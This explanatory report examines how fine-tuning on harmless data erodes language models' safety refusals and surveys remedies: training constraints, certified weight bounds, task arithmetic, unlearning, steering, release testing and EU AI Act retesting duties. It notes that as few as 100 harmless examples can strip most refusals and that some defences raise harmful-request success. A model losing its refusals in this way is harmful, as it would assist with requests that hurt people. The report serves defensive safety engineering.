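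The method preserves whatever the model already does, including its existing biases. The main experiments protected scores for stereotypes, truthfulness and general ability, so they don't show that it can protect refusals. To keep refusals, a team would have to include harmful requests in the reference set, and the model might still stop refusing harmful requests unlike those.

### Mixing in safety data and constraining training

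Teams often try to prevent forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones. *SAFE-DRIFT* compares this approach with its own data selection method on code, adding reference examples to rival methods' selections at 10% or 20% of the training data. Its selection produced the largest programming gain and the least drift, without any reference examples in training. The paper also tests penalising the KL divergence from the original model during training, which reduced drift but generally lowered task performance somewhat.

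Some defences designed to protect a model's safety during training can make the model less safe. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* compares several of them on harmless data. After medical training, harmful requests succeeded 14% of the time with no defence and 99% of the time with a defence called Vaccine. After finance training, the rates were 81% and 94%. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal states during training so that it learns to withstand harmful data. According to the paper, when the data contains nothing harmful, these disturbances push the model towards harmful behaviour. Another defence, SAP, relies on a detector that was trained on harmful examples and never responds to harmless ones.

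The paper's own method keeps a frozen copy of the safe model. During training, it searches for small disturbances that would push the new model's answers furthest from the copy's, and penalises the difference. A second penalty limits changes in the layers that drift most. With both penalties, harmful requests succeeded 4.0% of the time after medical training and 2.0% after finance training, compared with 4.5% before any fine-tuning. After code training, the model solved 78% of programming problems, compared with 72% for a model trained without a defence. These results come from the people who designed the method, which is new, so other groups need to repeat them.

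Seth and colleagues' comparison supports the warning about published defences. Seven defences, including SAP, barely outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families, with average refusal rates of 22% or less. The results for Vaccine are harder to reconcile. Seth and colleagues list it with gradient surgery, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety, and report one very good result for the pair, which may be due more to gradient surgery than to Vaccine.

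### Whether constraints hold as training continues

Springer and colleagues' theory of curvature implies that a constraint based on the model's starting point can keep the first steps of training away from the sensitive directions, but later steps may still bend into them. This objection applies to many of these methods, including *SAFE-DRIFT*, which calculates the Fisher matrix and all the gradients only once, before training. The paper acknowledges that its analysis assumes a small update, and warns that the analysis may fail for reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further.

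The approximation was a useful but imperfect guide in their experiments. As they varied the budget, the predicted drift tended to rise and fall with the drift they measured after training, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in the medical experiment and 0.67 in the one on emotional conversations. But when they repeated the coding experiment on five models, their method had the lowest predicted drift in all five and the lowest measured drift in only two. The bending of the path or errors from working in so few directions could explain the difference.

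Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), another constraint fixed at the start, penalises changes to weights that the Fisher matrix identifies as important. In *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests only from 14% to 9.5% in medicine and from 81% to 78.5% in finance. This fits the objection, but EWC could also have failed because its Fisher estimate missed the weights that matter for refusal.

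Gradient surgery did much better in Seth and colleagues' tests. It compares the task and safety gradients throughout training, so it can adjust when training changes direction. The objection therefore seems to apply more to fixed constraints than to constraints on individual steps. However, Seth and colleagues trained for only one epoch, and they leave open whether any of the repairs would survive repeated rounds of fine-tuning. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* found that most of the internal change came within the first 50 to 250 steps. If refusals fail that early, a constraint that holds only briefly may still prevent much of the damage.

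### Certified bounds on updates

A constraint can still work when training follows a curved path if it covers every set of weights the model could end up with. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives each weight a permitted range and proves that the model keeps a minimum accuracy on an earlier task for every combination of weights within those ranges. After any update, the software moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method was used for the update.

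The proof tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can output. Suppose a unit computes w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2, where w₁ may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and w₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges, up to the final layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other, the model classifies that example correctly for every permitted combination of weights. To find useful weight ranges, the software widens them while checking that the worst-case accuracy stays above the required level. One such check takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

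The certificate needs a margin because the number of test examples is limited. With N examples, the true accuracy is at least the certified figure minus √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), with probability at least 1 − β. For 1,000 examples and a β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 80% on the test means at least 76.1% on similar data, with 95% confidence.

Nobody has yet applied this to a chat model's refusals. The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified as a whole was a small handwritten-digit classifier with two eight-channel convolutional layers and one further layer. For ResNet18, a larger image model, they certified only the last layer. The method treats the ranges as independent, so the worst cases accumulate and the bounds loosen in deeper and wider networks. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change.

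Tight ranges can also prevent learning. In one test with digits, a model whose weights were kept within their certified ranges reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. When the researchers used a sample of the second task to decide which weights most needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs.

The approach is closer to practical use for safety filters. The researchers trained a single layer to recognise hate speech from the text representations of five frozen language models. They certified its accuracy on one dataset and then updated it on five others. The updated layer kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset, and its accuracy on the new ones was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint. A company that regularly updates such a filter could use this guarantee now. It would cover only text like the original test data, so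 a new kind of abuse could still get through.

Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of a model's current answers can guarantee its safety after an update. Their proof doesn't rule out safety certificates that depend on access to the model's weights and a limit on how much an update can change them.

### Adding safety back after training

If the model has already lost its refusals, a team can try to add them back without retraining. Task arithmetic does this with subtraction and addition:

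θ_new = θ_tuned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base)

The difference in brackets is the change safety training made to the weights, and α sets how much of that change to add. If safety training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, and the fine-tuned model has 0.30 for the same weight, an α of 0.2 changes it to 0.304. All three models must have the same architecture, and the method works only if the change that made one model safer has a similar effect on the fine-tuned model. It may not, since Ponkshe and colleagues found safety entangled with general learning.

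The results of task arithmetic depend heavily on its strength, α. After fine-tuning, the clinical assistant refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests and scored 50.6% on the medical exam. When Seth and colleagues applied task arithmetic at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. Random guessing on an exam with four options would score about 25%, so the patch had broken the model rather than just making it less safe. With α at 0.2, the refusal rate rose to 72.0% and the exam score was almost unchanged at 50.0%.

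Another method, SafeMerge, changes only the layers whose updates seem to conflict with safety. It also brought HarmBench refusals to 72.0%, with an exam score of 53.1% and a better result on AdvBench. Each repair took less than five seconds but recovered only about half of the refusals that fine-tuning had removed. A third method, RESTA, raised refusals slightly on HarmBench but lowered them on AdvBench from 81.5% to 76.5%, so a team that ran only HarmBench could have thought it harmless.

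Unlearning takes longer because it trains the model further. Negative preference optimisation, the version that did best in Seth and colleagues' tests, makes a listed set of harmful answers less likely and uses other examples to help preserve the model's useful behaviour. A team using it must therefore be able to list the harmful answers in advance.

The table compares average refusal rates across seven tests for the best result of each type. Gradient surgery restarts from the original model and repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint, so it isn't strictly a repair.

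| Model and training data | Original | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Gradient surgery | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic was enough to repair mild damage. In the worst case, the smaller Llama trained on code, it raised the refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%, while gradient surgery raised it to 89.0% and unlearning to 99.1%. Seth and colleagues ran each method once and picked the best result of each type, so small differences between methods mean little. They tested the models in 16-bit form, and compression has restored unlearned text in other models, so a team that plans to compress a repaired model should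 test the compressed copy.

### Repaired models that refuse too much

In nine of the twelve repairs in the table, the repaired model refused more than the original did. For task arithmetic, one likely reason is that Seth and colleagues' "aligned" model is the original chat model with extra preference training, so the patch adds safety training that the original never had. Part of the increase may be welcome, because the original models answered about a fifth of the harmful requests. But Seth and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for these repairs, so the table doesn't show how usable the repaired models are.

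*Safety Direction Adapter* reports how three quick repairs affected both safety and usefulness in eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal states as it runs, raised the average safety score by 5.8 points. However, it lowered general ability, and the models accepted fewer harmless requests that sound alarming (16.2%, down from 30.0%). RESTA improved safety by almost the same amount, and acceptance of these harmless requests rose slightly.

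Their own method gave the largest gain in safety, 8.5 points, and reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 2.1 points. It first finds a direction v in the chat model's internal states that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then changes certain weight matrices W in the fine-tuned model by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The patch multiplies the part of each matrix's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ at 0.2, the usual setting for the small models, that part grows by 20%. Finding v takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor, and the same patch works on any model fine-tuned from the same original. A team can attach or remove it like a LoRA.

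Despite the average result, three of the eight models got worse overall when safety, resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability were weighted equally. In a larger test on models related to Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6. The choice of harmless prompts used to calculate v made a large difference. When the researchers calculated v for two of the models using ordinary Alpaca instructions instead of test questions, acceptance of harmless requests rose instead of falling.

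The labels are also uncertain. The three judge models gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of answers, and using one judge instead of the majority could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak grounds for choosing one over another.

The fastest repair in the earlier experiments was brief safety training, in which ten example refusals, or even one, brought unsafe answers back to zero. This repair needs the same check, because a single example of refusing doesn't teach a model when to help.

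### Steering and filters at run time

Steering changes a model's internal states while it generates an answer, without changing its weights. It suits a team that can't edit the weights but controls the software that runs the model. The repair exists only in that software, so an update that removes it would restore the unrepaired model under the same name.

Seth and colleagues combined steering with a weight repair for the credit-risk assistant. The weight repair alone raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original 91.5%, but 91.7% of the fair-lending answers still cited a protected attribute. Strong steering in the late layers, where the damage seemed to be, made the assistant much less useful. Gentler steering in early layers raised fair-lending refusals back to the original 8.3% and cut biased answers to 83.3%, without lowering the quality of the assistant's decisions.

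The original figure was 66.7%, so the assistant remained more biased than before fine-tuning. Methods that restore refusals may do little for bias, because a fair lending decision requires the model to answer while ignoring someone's sex or religion. It might work better to remove biased decisions and protected attributes from the training data and then repeat the fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this on the assistant.

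Filters can catch some of what the other repairs miss. Seth and colleagues also filtered the credit-risk assistant's output, but they don't report how much this helped. A filter for dangerous requests may not flag a polite, well-argued loan rejection. Refusal-gated decoding is a more targeted remedy when the model has retained its refusals but sampling suppresses them.

### A release routine

A repair also changes the model, so a team needs a routine that covers both repairs and updates. It should start by recording the whole configuration, from the weights to the filters, along with the test prompts and the judge model. SafeTune can keep the details of a repair in a single file so the team can repeat it later.

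The team should permanently add every failure it fixes to its regression suite. Storing several wordings of each request helps, because a repair may fix only the wording that someone complained about. The team should keep these prompts out of all training data. Over the years, the suite will reflect past mistakes more than current use, so it also needs new prompts.

Different changes call for different tests. The table gives a reasonable minimum based on the regressions that researchers have found.

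| Change | What to test first |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Refusals, over-refusal and bias in each language people use; anything the model was meant to unlearn |
| Compressed weights or cache | The same prompts on the compressed copy, looking at individual flips as well as the average |
| Decoding settings | Several answers to each prompt at the new settings |
| Chat template or serving software | Whether the model receives the same tokens as before; refusals under normal server load |
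| System prompt or filter | Harmful and harmless requests sent through the complete service |
| New version from a provider | The full set of tests, including code security and staying within permissions |
| Safety repair | Harmless requests, the model's main task and safety tests that the repair didn't target |

If a team makes several changes together, it should test the product after the last one. A model that passes after fine-tuning may fail after compression, and testing each step separately won't reveal how the steps interact. Separate tests still help find the cause of a failure.

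The team should set its thresholds before seeing any results, with separate limits for unsafe answers, over-refusal and task performance. Otherwise, people who have spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad result. SafeTune includes a release gate that holds back a repaired model until it meets the chosen thresholds.

Teams should be able to restore an earlier version of a model because tests will miss some regressions. Detaching a LoRA restores the old weights in moments, and SafeTune stores each repaired model as a version that a team can restore. But nobody has tested the old weights with a new template or new software, so the team should keep the complete old configuration ready to run. Restoring the old version also brings back its faults, including any security problem that the update fixed. Customers of a hosted model have less control because the provider may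 withdraw the earlier version, but they can at least test a replacement before that happens.

### Who has to retest

Under the European Union's AI Act, most companies that fine-tune a general-purpose model don't take on the legal duties of its provider. In its 2025 guidelines, summarised in its *General FAQ*, the European Commission interprets the Act to mean that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its duties are limited to documenting the modification and the new data it used.

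If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

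Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes all its weights on five million. Computing power grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the customer uses about one three-millionth of the original amount. Yet in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor guide to how much safety a change removes.

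The rules differ when the original provider fine-tunes its own model after release. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the result counts as the same model at a later stage of its life, however much computing power the provider uses. The provider's duties therefore continue. For models with systemic risk, these include evaluating the model, testing it with adversarial prompts and reporting serious incidents. Providers of other models don't have these duties, but they do have to keep their documentation up to date.

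The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company can have separate duties depending on how it uses a model. The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Systems already in service by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although the position of public authorities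 is unclear. Whether fine-tuning counts as a significant change could therefore decide whether an older recruitment tool has to comply.

The same amendment allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. That should make it easier to check whether an updated model treats groups differently, both in high-risk systems and in others.

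For medical devices, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets manufacturers plan updates in advance if they can demonstrate beforehand that the updates will be safe. This condition is hard to meet for a language model because the only proofs available cover much smaller systems.

For now, a European company that fine-tunes a chat model for customer service usually has no duty under the Act's rules for general-purpose models to retest it. The original provider's evaluation can't replace a new test because, as Khan and colleagues concluded, it is a poor basis for judging models built on the original. Customers who want evidence about the model they are using may have to ask for it in their contracts.
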